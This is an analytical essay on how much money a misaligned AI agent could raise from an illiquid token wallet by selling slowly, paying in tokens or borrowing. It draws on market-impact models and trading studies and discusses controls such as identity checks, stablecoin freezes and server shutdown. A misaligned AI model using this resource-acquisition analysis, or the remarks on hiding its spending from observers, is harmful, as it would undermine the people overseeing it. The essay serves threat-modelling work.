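# Whether illiquid token wealth limits an AI agent that spends slowly, pays in tokens or borrows

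## How market value differs from spendable value, and three ways to spend without selling everything

Some AI agents, meaning software systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, control cryptocurrency wallets. Suppose one of these agents has acquired goals its developers would never endorse, and wants to rent computers and pay people to pursue them. Its wallet holds 25 million units of a little-known token, and the latest buyer paid $1 per unit. A tracking website would list the wallet at $25 million, but the agent may not be able to spend that much.

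People often say that an AI agent holding $25 million in tokens could spend far less than that, because selling the whole holding would sharply lower the price. Some people find this limit reassuring. But the agent could instead sell a little each day, pay people in tokens, or borrow against what it owns. The reassurance is justified only if these options don't let it spend much more.

### What the last price measures

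A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Most tokens have no fixed dollar value, but issuers design stablecoins, such as Circle's USDC, to stay worth one dollar. Memecoins trade on a joke or a famous name. Bloomberg Businessweek pointed out in a feature on the memecoin business that such a token never produces anything or earns any cash, so its buyers profit only if other people push the price up. When a company's shares fall far enough, its earnings start to attract bargain hunters, but a memecoin has no earnings to attract them.

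A token's market capitalization is its last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation. The market value of a holding is that price multiplied by the number of tokens held, which is how the wallet is valued at $25 million. Neither calculation includes the number of people waiting to buy.

How much the agent can get for its tokens depends on where it sells them. On an exchange with an order book, buyers post offers, and a large sale fills them from the highest to the lowest. Market depth is the amount a holder can sell before the price falls by a given percentage. Many small tokens trade instead against a liquidity pool, a shared reserve of two assets from which an automated exchange quotes prices and pays sellers. A pool can't pay out more than it contains, so if the only pool for the agent's token holds $1 million in USDC, selling all 25 million tokens there will bring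 in less than $1 million. The agent could also try an over-the-counter sale, a private deal for a large block, but the buyer would then face the same thin market and will probably want a discount.

Spendable value is the goods, services or dollars that a holder can get for a holding within a stated time, after all selling costs. For a thinly traded token, it differs from market value mostly because selling the token lowers its price, an effect called price impact.

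*Where does the wealth go when asset prices go down?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, gives an example with shares. A company has 1 million shares, of which 1,000 trade on a given day at $300, so its market capitalization is $300 million. Someone who owns the other 999,000 has $299.7 million on paper, but trying to sell them all would multiply the day's supply about a thousandfold. A big sale by a prominent owner might also convince investors that something is wrong with the company. Nobody can calculate the cash value beforehand, because the only way to discover the price impact is to sell.

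Tokens make the problem worse, since anyone can create them for almost nothing. In *No, Trump didn't make $50 billion from his memecoin*, Molly White imagines creating a billion units of "MollyCoin" and persuading one person to buy one for $1, which gives MollyCoin a market capitalization of $1 billion. She calls such figures notional value. Her article is about the memecoin that Donald Trump launched in January 2025. With 200 million tokens in circulation at about $53, its market capitalization was around $10.7 billion. Newspapers multiplied the price by all 1 billion tokens due for release over three years, which gave totals from about $20 billion to $70 billion. This calculation, called the "fully diluted valuation", assumes that people will buy 800 million more tokens at the same price.

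The token's market capitalization peaked above $14.75 billion and stood at $3.72 billion about three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective* that by July 2026 the token traded at $1.68, down 97% from its high. Shortly after the launch, a market review in Crypto Valley Journal found that the token's market depth, measured as the orders within 2% of the current price, was far below that of the older memecoin Dogecoin.

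White's most useful case for the $25 million wallet is a theft in which hackers took tokens with a headline value of $166 million. Their attempt to sell the tokens crashed the price, and they got only about $3 million, or 2%. At that rate, the agent would get $500,000 for its tokens.

For a large holding of a thinly traded token, price times quantity is a nearly useless measure of the cash it would bring. But White says the calculation works well for modest amounts of popular tokens, so someone with hundreds of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can expect roughly the listed price. This objection to price times quantity would also barely apply if the agent held its $25 million in USDC.

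A small fraction of a token holding's paper value can still be a lot of money. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Trump's financial disclosures show $636 million of income from the memecoin. Affiliates of his company own roughly 80% of the supply. At $53 a token, that share of the planned billion tokens was worth about $42 billion on paper, so the income is around 1.5% of the paper value. Some of the income may not have come from selling tokens, because Trump earns a fee whenever the token trades, which an ordinary holder does not.

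### The reply, claim by claim

**The agent can sell slowly.** The closest precedent is an argument about human billionaires in *1-pixel-wealth* (Korostoff, 2021). Korostoff calculates that selling a trillion dollars of shares over five years would make up about 0.16% of all US share trading in that time. He is answering people who say that the very rich could never turn their shares into cash without a crash, and he calls the instant fire sale a straw man. The 0.16% is a participation rate, the fraction of all trading in an asset over a period that comes from one seller.

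Korostoff spreads his sales across a stock market in which $122 trillion changes hands each year, but one small token trades far less. Suppose the agent's token trades $500,000 a day. At a participation rate of 0.16%, the agent could sell $800 a day and would need about 85 years to sell its holding. It would have to supply 10% of all trading every day to finish in 500 days, with no guarantee that the price would hold. Even the $500,000 may be inflated, since White describes wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to fake demand, as common across crypto markets.

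Selling slowly does help, though. Black (1995), in *Equilibrium Exchanges*, argued that faster execution costs a trader more, and that unhurried orders can signal that the trader has no special information. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo (2008) describe large orders in ordinary financial markets that take months to complete because so little is on offer at any moment. Selling slowly works for an agent only if new buyers keep arriving for as long as it sells and stay calm about who is selling. The second condition may be harder to meet. In *Issue 92*, White expected that significant sales by the Trump family of WLFI, a token from another of its ventures, would set off a panic as investors tried to interpret them. An agent whose own fame supports its token is in a similar position, and anyone who knows its wallet address can watch the tokens leave.

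The agent also needs permission to sell. The WLFI team froze the wallet of its largest known outside investor, Justin Sun, after he moved about 55 million of his tokens. White notes that the team may have done this because it was worried about the falling price. Bitcoin has no built-in way to freeze a wallet, but tokens with a central issuer often do.

**The agent can pay in tokens.** If a programmer or a computing company accepts tokens directly, the agent doesn't have to sell them on the market. The recipient has to want the token, or at least accept it near its listed price. A programmer who takes 10,000 tokens and sells them that afternoon affects the price as much as if the agent had sold them, and will presumably ask for extra tokens for the trouble. Paying in tokens therefore avoids the market only if the agent can find suppliers who will keep the tokens or pass them to someone else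 who will.

**The agent can borrow** dollars or stablecoins by pledging its tokens as collateral. White mentions that the Trump family could do this with its WLFI. The loan-to-value ratio is the amount borrowed divided by the market value of the collateral, so a $5 million loan against the whole $25 million holding has a ratio of 20%. If the price drops until the collateral no longer safely covers the loan, the lender sells the collateral. Traders call this forced sale liquidation.

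Borrowing raises more than selling only if a lender advances more than the collateral would fetch in a forced sale. A careful lender won't do this, because the forced sale would happen in the same thin market, but a careless one might. An ordinary borrower wants its collateral back, whereas a dangerous agent with no reputation to protect can spend the $5 million and leave the lender with 25 million tokens it can't resell for that much. The agent has in effect sold its tokens for 20 cents each to a lender that didn't mean to buy them.

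The three routes are therefore not fully independent, because most of the tokens are eventually offered to the same buyers, whether by the agent, a programmer or a lender. The exceptions are people who keep the tokens they receive and lenders who misjudge the tokens' value.

### Who has made the argument

No published work appears to make all three claims together about AI agents. Several authors have made the broader point that a wallet gives an agent access to goods and labor. *Terminal Of Truths*, an October 2024 report by the blockchain analytics firm Arkham, profiled Truth Terminal, a chatbot known for promoting a memecoin. It suggested that future agents could hire freelancers and pay for servers on their own, but noted that people still had to set up this one's wallet. The profile also shows why a treasury, the assets in wallets that belong to an agent or project, should be distinguished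 from the value of its token. Truth Terminal's wallet held about $656,000 when the memecoin's market capitalization had passed $300 million.

Marino and Juels (2025) make the more careful case in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They argue that cryptocurrency lets agents raise capital, buy computing power and hire helpers in the physical world, some of whom may not realize that they work for a machine. They call acquiring crypto "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources" because it's so easy to swap for goods and services. That premise is fair for bitcoin or USDC, but it is in dispute for 25 million units of an obscure token. Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with control, which they think remains possible because exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money can check identities and stablecoin issuers can freeze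 funds. They also expect that some agents could get around these checks by using lax exchanges or services that obscure where funds came from.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. They say a wallet lets an agent make payments without a human approving each one, but ordinary payment systems can do that too. A wallet doesn't make the agent smarter or harder to switch off. This is particularly relevant to selling slowly, because an agent that needs 500 days to sell its tokens could have its servers shut down before it finishes.

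### A limit on the total and a limit on the rate

Official definitions of liquidity include a deadline. The US rules for investment funds in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) class an investment as illiquid if the fund reasonably expects that it can't sell the investment within seven calendar days without significantly changing its market value. An agent faces no such rule and may be willing to wait much longer than a week. Whether waiting helps depends on the kind of price impact. *Dynamic Trading*, a theoretical paper on how large traders behave, models the price as depending on both how fast someone is trading and how much they have traded in total. Selling more slowly reduces only the first effect.

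Go back to the wallet, and let the agent sell 50,000 tokens a day for 500 days. If the price stays at $1, it eventually collects the full $25 million, but only $1.5 million of it in the first 30 days. That is a limit on the rate. Now suppose that the price halves every 100 days, because the selling wears buyers out or because the joke gets old. The agent collects about $7 million over the whole period, more than half of it in the first 100 days, and there is little left to gain by carrying on. That is a limit on the total. (Both price paths are invented, and real ones could easily be worse.)

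How much either limit matters depends on what the agent wants to buy. Illiquidity doesn't stop it from paying a $20,000 monthly server bill on either path. It can't afford a $5 million purchase due next month on either path, though it could with enough time. A $15 million project would be slow to fund on the first path and impossible on the second.

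## What models say about selling a little at a time

How much an agent can get for 25 million tokens depends on how far each sale lowers the price and whether the price recovers before the next sale. Finance researchers have modeled both, mostly for traders selling large blocks of shares.

Applying these models to the agent's token requires a few more details. The token still trades at $1, and 500 million are in circulation, so the market capitalization is $500 million and the agent owns 5% of the supply. The main liquidity pool contains 1 million tokens and $1 million in USDC. Trading across all venues totals $10 million a day, twenty times the $500,000 in the earlier example, so the agent can now sell much more easily.

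### Selling everything at once

Many pools, including those on the exchange Uniswap, follow the constant-product rule described in *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (Angeris, Kao and colleagues, 2019). Ignoring fees, the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade. The quoted price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens.

The agent's pool starts with 1 million tokens and $1 million, so the product of the two amounts is 1 trillion. If the agent sells all 25 million of its tokens to the pool, the pool then holds 26 million tokens and must keep about $38,500 for the product to stay at 1 trillion. The agent receives the other $961,500, or about 3.8 cents per token.

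The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call the dollars in the pool R and the market value of the holding H. At the quoted price the pool's tokens are also worth R, so adding the holding makes the token side (R + H)/R times as large. The dollar side has to shrink by the same factor, from R to R²/(R + H). The seller receives the difference:

proceeds = R·H/(R + H)

The seller always receives less than R, however many tokens they sell. In *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4*, Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente (2026) prove the same for pools that charge a fee, using software to check every step of the proof. A 0.3% fee would cost the agent only about $110, because it works like a small cut in the number of tokens sold, and the last tokens bring in almost nothing. The first million tokens bring in $500,000, while the other 24 million together bring in about $461,500.

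### Why splitting the sale isn't enough

If nobody else trades, an agent that sells its tokens a little at a time raises no more than it would by selling them all at once. Dessalvi and colleagues prove that without fees, two sales in a row bring exactly as much as one combined sale, and that with fees they bring slightly less. In one of their examples, a trader sells 100 units into a pool that holds 400 units of that token and 600 of another, and gets back 119.712 units of the other token. Selling 40 units and then 60 returns 119.696. If the agent sold 100,000 tokens a day for 250 days, it would receive the same $0.96 million as from a single sale, and just over half of it would arrive in the first ten days.

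Splitting helps only if other people put dollars back into the pool between sales. Suppose they restore it every night to 1 million tokens and $1 million. Each daily sale then brings about $90,900, and 250 of them bring $22.7 million. The agent sells the same tokens into the same pool in both cases, so the extra money comes from those other people.

Some of the dollars that refill the pool may come from traders who profit from price differences between exchanges. A sale of 100,000 tokens lowers the pool's price by about 17%. If the token still sells for nearly $1 somewhere else, these traders buy it from the pool, paying dollars into it, and resell the token there. Angeris and colleagues show that this keeps the pool's price within roughly the trading fee of the outside price if the outside market is liquid enough. But the traders only move the agent's tokens to another exchange, where someone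 still has to buy them. If the pool is the only serious market, the dollars have to come from people who want to own the token. The people who supplied the pool's reserves can also withdraw them, and then every later sale lowers the price more than it would have.

### The square-root formula

The pool formula describes a sale into money that is already there. For a seller who waits for new buyers, the standard tool comes from research on order books. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, use it to argue that investors should value a large holding at what an orderly sale would bring, and stop relying on the last traded price. Their estimate of price impact is

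I = Yσ√(Q/V)

- I is the expected fall in price by the time the last token sells, as a fraction of the starting price.
- Q is the number of tokens the seller wants to sell.
- V is the number of tokens that trade on a normal day.
- σ (sigma) is the daily volatility, meaning the typical size of a day's price move, again as a fraction.
- Y is a constant that researchers estimate from past trades. Bouchaud (2022), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, gives about 0.5 for US stocks, and *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) puts it at about 0.7 for Apple's shares, or 0.34 after a correction.

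Because the price falls with the square root of the amount sold, selling four times as much only doubles the fall. Bouchaud attributes this to people who would buy at some lower price but haven't posted an offer. Few of them are waiting just below the current price, and their number grows in proportion to the distance from it. A 2% fall therefore reaches four times as much buying interest as a 1% fall, since it covers twice the range and the buyers are on average twice as dense. Other researchers have other explanations, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus on which is right.

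The seller doesn't suffer the full fall on every token, because the early ones go at close to the starting price. The average height of a square-root curve is two-thirds of its final height, so Caccioli and colleagues value a holding at

p₀·Q·(1 − ⅔I)

where p₀ is the price before the sale begins. The two-thirds depends on the square root. As Said (2022), in *Market Impact*, works out for a general family of curves, a price that fell in direct proportion to the amount sold would give an average loss of half the final fall.

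For the agent, Q/V is 25 million divided by 10 million, or 2.5. Suppose the token's price typically moves 10% a day, about five times as much as a typical stock's price, and set Y to 1. The expected fall in price is 10% × √2.5, or about 15.8%, and the average loss is two-thirds of that, or about 10.5%. The holding would then be worth $22.4 million, or $23.7 million if Y were 0.5.

That is more than twenty times the $0.96 million from the pool, for the same tokens at the same starting price. The difference is so large because the pool holds a fixed $1 million, while buyers bring $10 million every day. Looking only at the pool's size would therefore badly underestimate what this agent could raise in a few weeks.

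Caccioli and colleagues note that the length of the sale doesn't appear in the formula. More trading takes place during a longer sale, but the price also varies more over that time, and the two effects cancel. So once an agent is selling slowly enough for the formula to apply, slowing down further doesn't reduce its price impact. This is a problem for the simple argument that each extra week spent selling improves the price.

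### Liquid and illiquid assets

How large the loss is depends heavily on the asset. For someone who owns 5% of a typical listed company, Caccioli and colleagues estimate a fall of about 6%. (Their printed sum matches a Y of 1. With the 0.5 they say they are using, it would be about 3%.) They also work out the fall for particular assets, mostly with data from early 2008:

| Asset | Size of the sale | Expected fall in price |
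|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 futures | One day's trading | 1.6% |
| Microsoft shares | Ten days' trading | 6.3% |
| Club Med shares (a small French company) | Ten days' trading | 13.5% |
| Credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) | About ten typical trades | 20% |

The credit default swaps trade privately, sometimes only once a day, so the estimate for them uses the gap between buying and selling prices instead of volume. Caccioli and colleagues, like White, trust the last traded price only for small holdings of liquid assets, and they add the condition that the owner didn't buy them with borrowed money.

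The agent's token belongs near the bottom of the table. Selling two and a half days' worth of trading volume loses 15.8%. For ten days' volume, the formula gives a loss of about 32%, which is too large for the formula to be reliable. Even the worst of these losses is far smaller than the 96% the agent loses by selling all its tokens into the pool at once. An orderly sale of an illiquid asset loses a lot of money, but it usually leaves the seller with most of the asset's value.

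### Where the formula stops applying

Caccioli and colleagues limit the formula to price falls of less than roughly 20%. The agent's sale is within that limit only because the token is assumed to typically move 10% a day. At 13%, the expected fall would be over 20%, and many small tokens are probably more volatile than that.

The sale must also be small compared with total trading while it lasts, typically no more than about 20%. At that pace the agent sells $2 million a day and needs 12.5 days. If it sells much faster, buyers can't replace their offers in time, volatility jumps, and the price falls much further than the square root implies. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) reports that the square root appears only when sellers split their orders and buyers keep coming back. The result in the pool also depended on this.

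The formula also stops applying when a sale is very slow. Would-be buyers have a price in mind and stick to it for a while as the market falls, which slows the decline. Eventually they forget that price and choose a new one based on the current market. Bouchaud thinks this memory lasts between a few days and a few weeks for stocks. In sales that last longer, price impact becomes linear, so selling twice as much lowers the price twice as far. Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2017), in *Market impact with multi-timescale liquidity*, find that in a very slow sale the price moves in a straight line and doesn't recover afterwards, because no one remembers the earlier price.

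For the part of the fall that lasts, Bouchaud derives the formula

lasting impact = ½σQ/(V√T)

where T is the length of the market's memory in days. For a typical stock with a memory of 20 days, selling 1% of the company lowers its price by about 1%. The agent's 5% would lower its token's price by about 3% if the token's buyers have memories that long. They may not. Bouchaud also considers the possibility that people revise their beliefs whenever the price has moved by about 10%, which takes this token a single day. In that case the lasting fall is 12.5%. The average loss over the sale would be half of this, leaving the agent with about $23.4 million. These figures are rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even a doubled loss would leave almost $22 million.

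On all of these estimates, the agent keeps most of its paper wealth if it sells carefully. But they are probably too generous because they assume an anonymous seller. Caccioli and colleagues explain that buyers react to an ordinary sale in a generic way because they can't tell who is selling or what the seller knows. Buyers can tell when a famous wallet is selling, so a panic like the one White expected from Trump family sales could push the price down much further than a formula fitted to anonymous orders implies.

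### Waiting has its own cost

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, treat a large sale as a trade-off. Selling quickly lowers the price more, while selling slowly leaves the unsold part exposed to whatever the price does next. As in *Dynamic Trading*, part of the price impact is permanent and part is temporary, and waiting reduces only the temporary part. (Their temporary impact grows in proportion to speed, so unlike the square-root formula, their model does reward a slower sale.)

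The test case is a trader with 1 million shares at $50, in a stock that trades 5 million shares a day. Under the model, selling everything on the first day has a known cost of about $2.6 million. Spreading the sale evenly over five days reduces the expected cost to about $660,000, but with a standard deviation of about $1 million, which leaves roughly a one in thirty chance of ending up worse off than by selling at once. A trader who doesn't mind risk should use all the time available, while a more cautious one should sell more at the start.

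The risk is much larger for the agent. If it sells evenly over 12.5 days and the token moves 10% a day, the same method gives a standard deviation of about $5 million. Over 250 days it gives about $23 million, nearly the whole value of the holding. That second figure is only a rough sign of the risk, because the model allows the price to drop below zero and isn't meant for such long sales. In return for that extra risk, the agent saves perhaps $1 million or $2 million in price impact.

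Software can carry out a slow sale. *Optimal Routing in the Presence of Hooks* (2025) describes pools that divide a large order into tiny pieces and execute them over time, so the seller pays the network's transaction fee only once. *Decentralised Finance and Automated Market Making* (2023) adapts the Almgren and Chriss approach to pools and finds that a trader should sell faster when the pool is deeper. These tools help an agent use the available buyers well, but they don't bring in new ones.

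Almgren and Chriss mostly assume that the price has no trend, which is reasonable for a sale that takes a week. They find that adding a rise of 10% a year hardly changes what the trader should do. A token that loses 1% of its value every day falls 25 times as fast as that price rises, and over 250 days the fall matters more than anything else in the model.

### The $25 million holding over 250 days

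Suppose the agent limits itself to a 1% participation rate and sells 100,000 tokens a day for 250 days. It receives $100,000 on the first day. Suppose also the price falls by 1% a day for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as people losing interest. The agent then collects about $9.2 million before price impact. It receives more than two-thirds of that in the first 100 days, and only about $8,000 on the last day.

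Other trends give very different totals. The table also includes an agent that sells ten times as fast, at 10% of all trading, which is still within the limits of the square-root formula. All the totals leave out price impact.

| Daily change in price | Total over 250 days at 1% of trading | Receipts on day 250 | Total over 25 days at 10% of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5% | $49.6 million | $346,000 | $26.6 million |
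| 0 | $25.0 million | $100,000 | $25.0 million |
| −0.5% | $14.3 million | $28,700 | $23.6 million |
| −1% | $9.2 million | $8,000 | $22.2 million |
| −2% | $5.0 million | $650 | $19.8 million |
| −5% | $2.0 million | under $1 | $14.5 million |

If the price holds, selling slowly works almost as well as its proponents claim. If the price rises, the agent ends up with more than the $25 million its tokens were worth on paper at the start, so market value isn't a reliable upper limit on what a patient seller can raise. An agent that promotes its own token well might cause such a rise, at least for a while. The models don't cover this because they treat the price trend as something the seller can't influence.

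A steady fall in price limits how much an agent can raise by selling slowly. If it sells the same number of tokens each day, starting at $100,000 a day, and the price drops 1% a day, it can never collect more than $100,000 divided by 0.01, or $10 million. Owning 250 million tokens instead of 25 million wouldn't raise that limit unless the agent sold more each day.

An agent that expects a decline should therefore sell faster. If it sells at 10% of trading volume while the price falls 1% a day, it collects $22.2 million in 25 days, or about $20 million after price impact estimated with the square-root formula. The cautious sale takes ten times as long and brings in less than half as much. It still brings in more than selling everything into the pool at once, unless the price falls by more than about 10% every day.

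Lower trading volume makes the sale take longer, so the agent loses more if the price keeps falling. Suppose the token trades only $1 million a day, either because it is less popular or because 90% of the reported $10 million is wash trading. At 1% of real trading, the agent sells $10,000 a day and needs 2,500 days, or almost seven years. It would collect the full $25 million if the price held throughout, but only about $1 million if the price fell 1% a day.

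The share of its paper wealth that the agent receives, before price impact, depends roughly on the daily price decline multiplied by the number of days it needs to sell. At 1% and 250 days the product is 2.5, and the agent gets 37% of the $25 million. Halving the decline or doubling the trading volume reduces the product to 1.25 and raises the share to 57%. Doubling Y from 0.5 to 1 reduces the agent's proceeds by only about 5%. The price decline still matters more than trading volume, because low volume alone only slows the sale, while a falling price limits the total the agent can raise.

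In practice, a token's price and the number of tokens traded are likely to fall together, since people who lose interest in a token also stop trading it. Suppose both fall by 1% a day, and the agent limits its sales to 1% of trading. After 250 days it has collected about $5 million and sold only 9.2 million tokens. The other 15.8 million have a market value of about $1.3 million, but daily trading has fallen to around $66,000.

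## What trading data show about prices after large sales

Selling a little each day raises more money than selling all at once only if the price recovers between sales. In the pool example, the agent's total rose from $0.96 million to $22.7 million on the assumption that buyers refilled the pool every night. Several research groups have measured how far prices recover, using records of large orders in bitcoin and company shares.

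The studies use similar methods. A trader with a lot to sell splits the order into many small trades, and the researchers measure how far the price has moved by the last trade, which is the order's peak impact. They then follow the price for hours, days or weeks. A single price path is mostly noise, so they average over very large numbers of orders, including purchases with the direction of the price change reversed. If a price falls 3% during a sale and then recovers to 1% below its starting point, one-third of the peak impact remains.

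### Bitcoin orders on MtGox

The evidence closest to the agent's situation comes from *A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin* (Donier and Bonart, 2015), which covers trading on MtGox, then the main bitcoin exchange, from August 2011 to November 2013. An anonymous source gave Donier and Bonart records that identified each trader by number, so they could piece together more than a million orders from about 13 million trades. MtGox charged 0.6% per trade, which kept most professional market makers away, and ordinary users mostly traded with each other. A small token's market is probably more like MtGox than like the market for Apple shares.

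The square-root pattern still held for orders that differed in size by a factor of 10,000. The constant Y averaged 0.9, close to the 1 in the agent's example and higher than the 0.5 that Bouchaud gives for US stocks.

To isolate the effect of a single order, Donier and Bonart selected orders that made up more than 75% of the market's net buying or selling, measured from the order's start until ten times its duration had passed. About 3% of orders qualified. After these orders, the price returned almost all the way to where it started. After ordinary orders, part of the price move lasted, because other people tended to trade in the same direction during the order and for a while afterwards.

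### Recovery over days and weeks

Most of the MtGox orders were short, and the studies of shares follow prices for longer. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, used about 8 million orders that institutional investors placed in US stocks between January 2007 and June 2010. On average, two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the close of the same day, and a little over half remained at the next day's close. After about 50 days, about a third of the peak remained, after correcting for other orders in the same direction.

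About a third of the peak impact seems to last, since half of two-thirds is one-third. (Bucci and colleagues give one-third in their introduction but later print the product of 2/3 and 1/2 as about 1/2, apparently by mistake.) A theoretical paper, *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* (2026), also treats a lasting share near one-third as typical, citing an earlier empirical report. But the figure is uncertain, because after 50 days the noise is so large that one of the curves Bucci and colleagues fit levels off at about 40% of the first day's impact, while another goes to zero.

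For the first two days, they fit a simple formula:

share remaining = (1 + z)^0.78 − z^0.78

Here z is the amount of trading since the order ended, divided by the amount of trading while it was running. When z is 1, 72% of the peak impact remains. The impact falls to half its peak when z is about 7, and to one-third when z is nearly 50, so the price recovers quickly at first and then very slowly. Recovery depends on trading rather than elapsed time, since the hours when the stock market is closed contribute little. If people trade a token less each month, each recovery will presumably take more days than the last.

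Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues (2014), in an earlier paper also called *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, found that prices recovered almost completely. They used 1.6 million orders from their own investment firm, Capital Fund Management, and the forecasts that led to each one. The orders covered shares in Europe, the US, Japan and Australia from 2011 to 2013. In the raw data, the price stayed for days near the average price at which the firm had traded, so most of the move looked permanent. Subtracting the estimated effect of the firm's later orders in the same share removed most of this impact, and also subtracting the price moves the firm had correctly forecast brought it close to zero after about ten days.

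Bacry, Iuga and colleagues (2014), in *Market impacts and the life cycle of investors orders*, found the same thing in nearly 400,000 orders that one European broker handled in 2010. In the raw data, prices kept drifting in the direction of the order for 20 days. After the researchers removed the effects of later orders and general market movements, no impact remained at the end of the 20 days.

### When the next sale comes before the recovery

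These results, which look good for a patient seller, describe an isolated order, whereas the agent would sell every day. Brokmann and colleagues subtract the effect of a trader's later orders, so their corrected data show what would happen if the agent stopped selling. Their raw data, in which the price hardly recovers for days, are closer to what a daily seller would experience.

The lasting part of each sale's impact builds up over repeated sales. Suppose the agent again sells 100,000 tokens a day. With a Y of 1, each day's sale has a peak impact of about 1% on the price. If one-third of that lasts, the agent's own selling lowers the price by about 0.33% a day. The table shows the total after 250 days, assuming each day's lasting impact is simply added to the earlier ones. The middle row assumes that about 15% of the impact lasts, which is the share Bucci and colleagues quote as remaining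 after 15 days for the Capital Fund Management orders.

| Share of each day's impact that lasts | Where the share comes from | Price after 250 days | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Isolated orders in Donier and Bonart | $1.00 | $25.0 million |
| 15% | Brokmann and colleagues, after 15 days | $0.69 | $20.9 million |
| One-third | Bucci and colleagues, after about 50 days | $0.43 | $17.0 million |

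The totals leave out the impact of the most recent sales, which hasn't faded yet and would cost the agent a few percent more. But adding up each day's impact probably overstates the fall. Donier and Bonart found that the impacts of different orders don't simply add up. Applied to the whole sale at once, the square-root formula gives a fall of about 16%, compared with 57% in the bottom row.

Brokmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this problem too, since it also adds orders together. They calculate that if five days of orders followed one square-root curve, the method would show the impact fading by about 60% even if none of it had faded. They repeated the analysis with pairs of days grouped together and got much the same answer, which suggests that most of the fading is real. These studies don't settle what happens over 250 days, because the share orders in all of them finished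 within a day, and Donier and Bonart treated about an hour without trading as the end of an order.

Even in the bottom row, the agent collects 68% of its paper wealth. A lasting fall of 0.33% a day hurts it much less than the 1% daily loss of interest in the earlier example, which left it with $9.2 million.

### Whether slower sales cost less

According to the square-root formula, a sale's price impact does not depend on how long the sale takes. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) find in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* that duration has almost no effect once an order lasts more than about 30 seconds. Bacry and colleagues, however, find that for a given share of the day's trading, doubling the time an order takes reduces its impact by about 16%.

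In Bitcoin trading on MtGox, by contrast, orders of the same size moved the price more when traders executed them slowly. Donier and Bonart think this was because a slow order gave other people time to notice the same news and trade on it too. Among isolated orders, slower trading lowered the impact, but the data were too noisy to estimate by how much.

Newer crypto data resemble the raw MtGox result. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, Barone and Lillo (2026) studied trading from July 2025 to March 2026 in 201 futures markets on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Their fitted formula implies that spreading an order of a given size over twice as much market activity raises its impact on the price by about 14%.

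Slow orders may also affect prices for longer. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, examined nearly 7 million orders in US stocks from 2007 to 2009. After long orders that made up a small part of trading, 80% to 100% of the peak price impact remained. After orders that made up a large part of trading, the price moved back towards its starting point. One likely reason for the difference is that the longest orders overlapped with about ten others, and overlapping orders went in the same direction slightly more often than not. Zarinelli and colleagues also suggest that other traders take longer to notice when a slow seller has stopped. This delay shouldn't be a problem for an agent with a public wallet, since anyone can see when tokens stop leaving it.

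Once an agent is selling slowly enough for buyers to keep up, taking even longer helps it only if other holders don't also sell during that time.

### Why the seller's motive matters

On an anonymous exchange, the price at first falls by about the same amount whatever the seller's reasons. Maitrier and colleagues tested this by taking public records of trades, assigning each trade at random to an imaginary trader, and grouping each trader's consecutive purchases or sales into orders. These orders had no plan or reason behind them, but they still produced the square-root pattern, and their impact faded at almost the same rate as that of the real orders in Bucci and colleagues' data. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that the short-run price move is mechanical and doesn't come from buyers guessing what a seller knows.

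The June 2026 study of Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, supports the same conclusion. It reconstructs 1,012 orders from anonymous trades and finds that the price moved in the direction of the order 86% of the time. Shuffling the buy and sell labels reduced that to 51%, about what chance would give. But the study only covers price moves while the orders were running, so it doesn't show whether prices recover afterward.

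The lasting effect of a sale on the price depends on why the seller sold. Bacry and colleagues describe a study by Gomes and Waelbroeck, who knew why investment funds had placed their orders. They called an order uninformed if the fund traded because clients had added or withdrawn money, and informed if its managers had changed their minds about what to own. They followed prices for 60 days and found that only informed orders had a lasting effect, although Donier and Bonart note that both kinds moved the price about equally at first.

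This makes sense for shares. If a fund sells because its clients need cash, nothing about the company has changed, and other investors can buy the shares slightly below their usual price. If the fund sells because it expects poor results, there is no reason for the price to recover once the results come out.

The agent does best if buyers think it is selling tokens to pay routine bills. If it sells 100,000 tokens every day to rent the same servers, buyers learn little about the token's future from each sale, and the lasting effect on the price should be small. The worst case is that buyers think the agent, as the main holder, is selling its whole holding. They will then expect another 24.9 million tokens to reach the market, and may also decide that the agent has lost interest in the project that made the token popular. They will offer less immediately, and the lower price will probably last.

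Buyers' beliefs about the sales can affect the price even if they are wrong. Donier and Bonart argue that the lasting part of an order's impact reflects how other traders behave afterwards, whether or not anyone has learned anything about the asset's value. A false rumor that the agent is leaving could therefore lower the price as much as a true one, if enough holders act on it. Even buyers who believe the agent is selling to pay for servers may expect it to keep selling, because the bills will recur.

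### Selling in public

A public wallet shows that tokens are leaving but not why. If the agent sells them for USDC, people can often see where the USDC goes next, and regular payments to a known computing company would support an innocent explanation for the sales. An agent with something to hide would not want to leave that trail, but hiding its purchases would remove the best evidence that its sales are routine.

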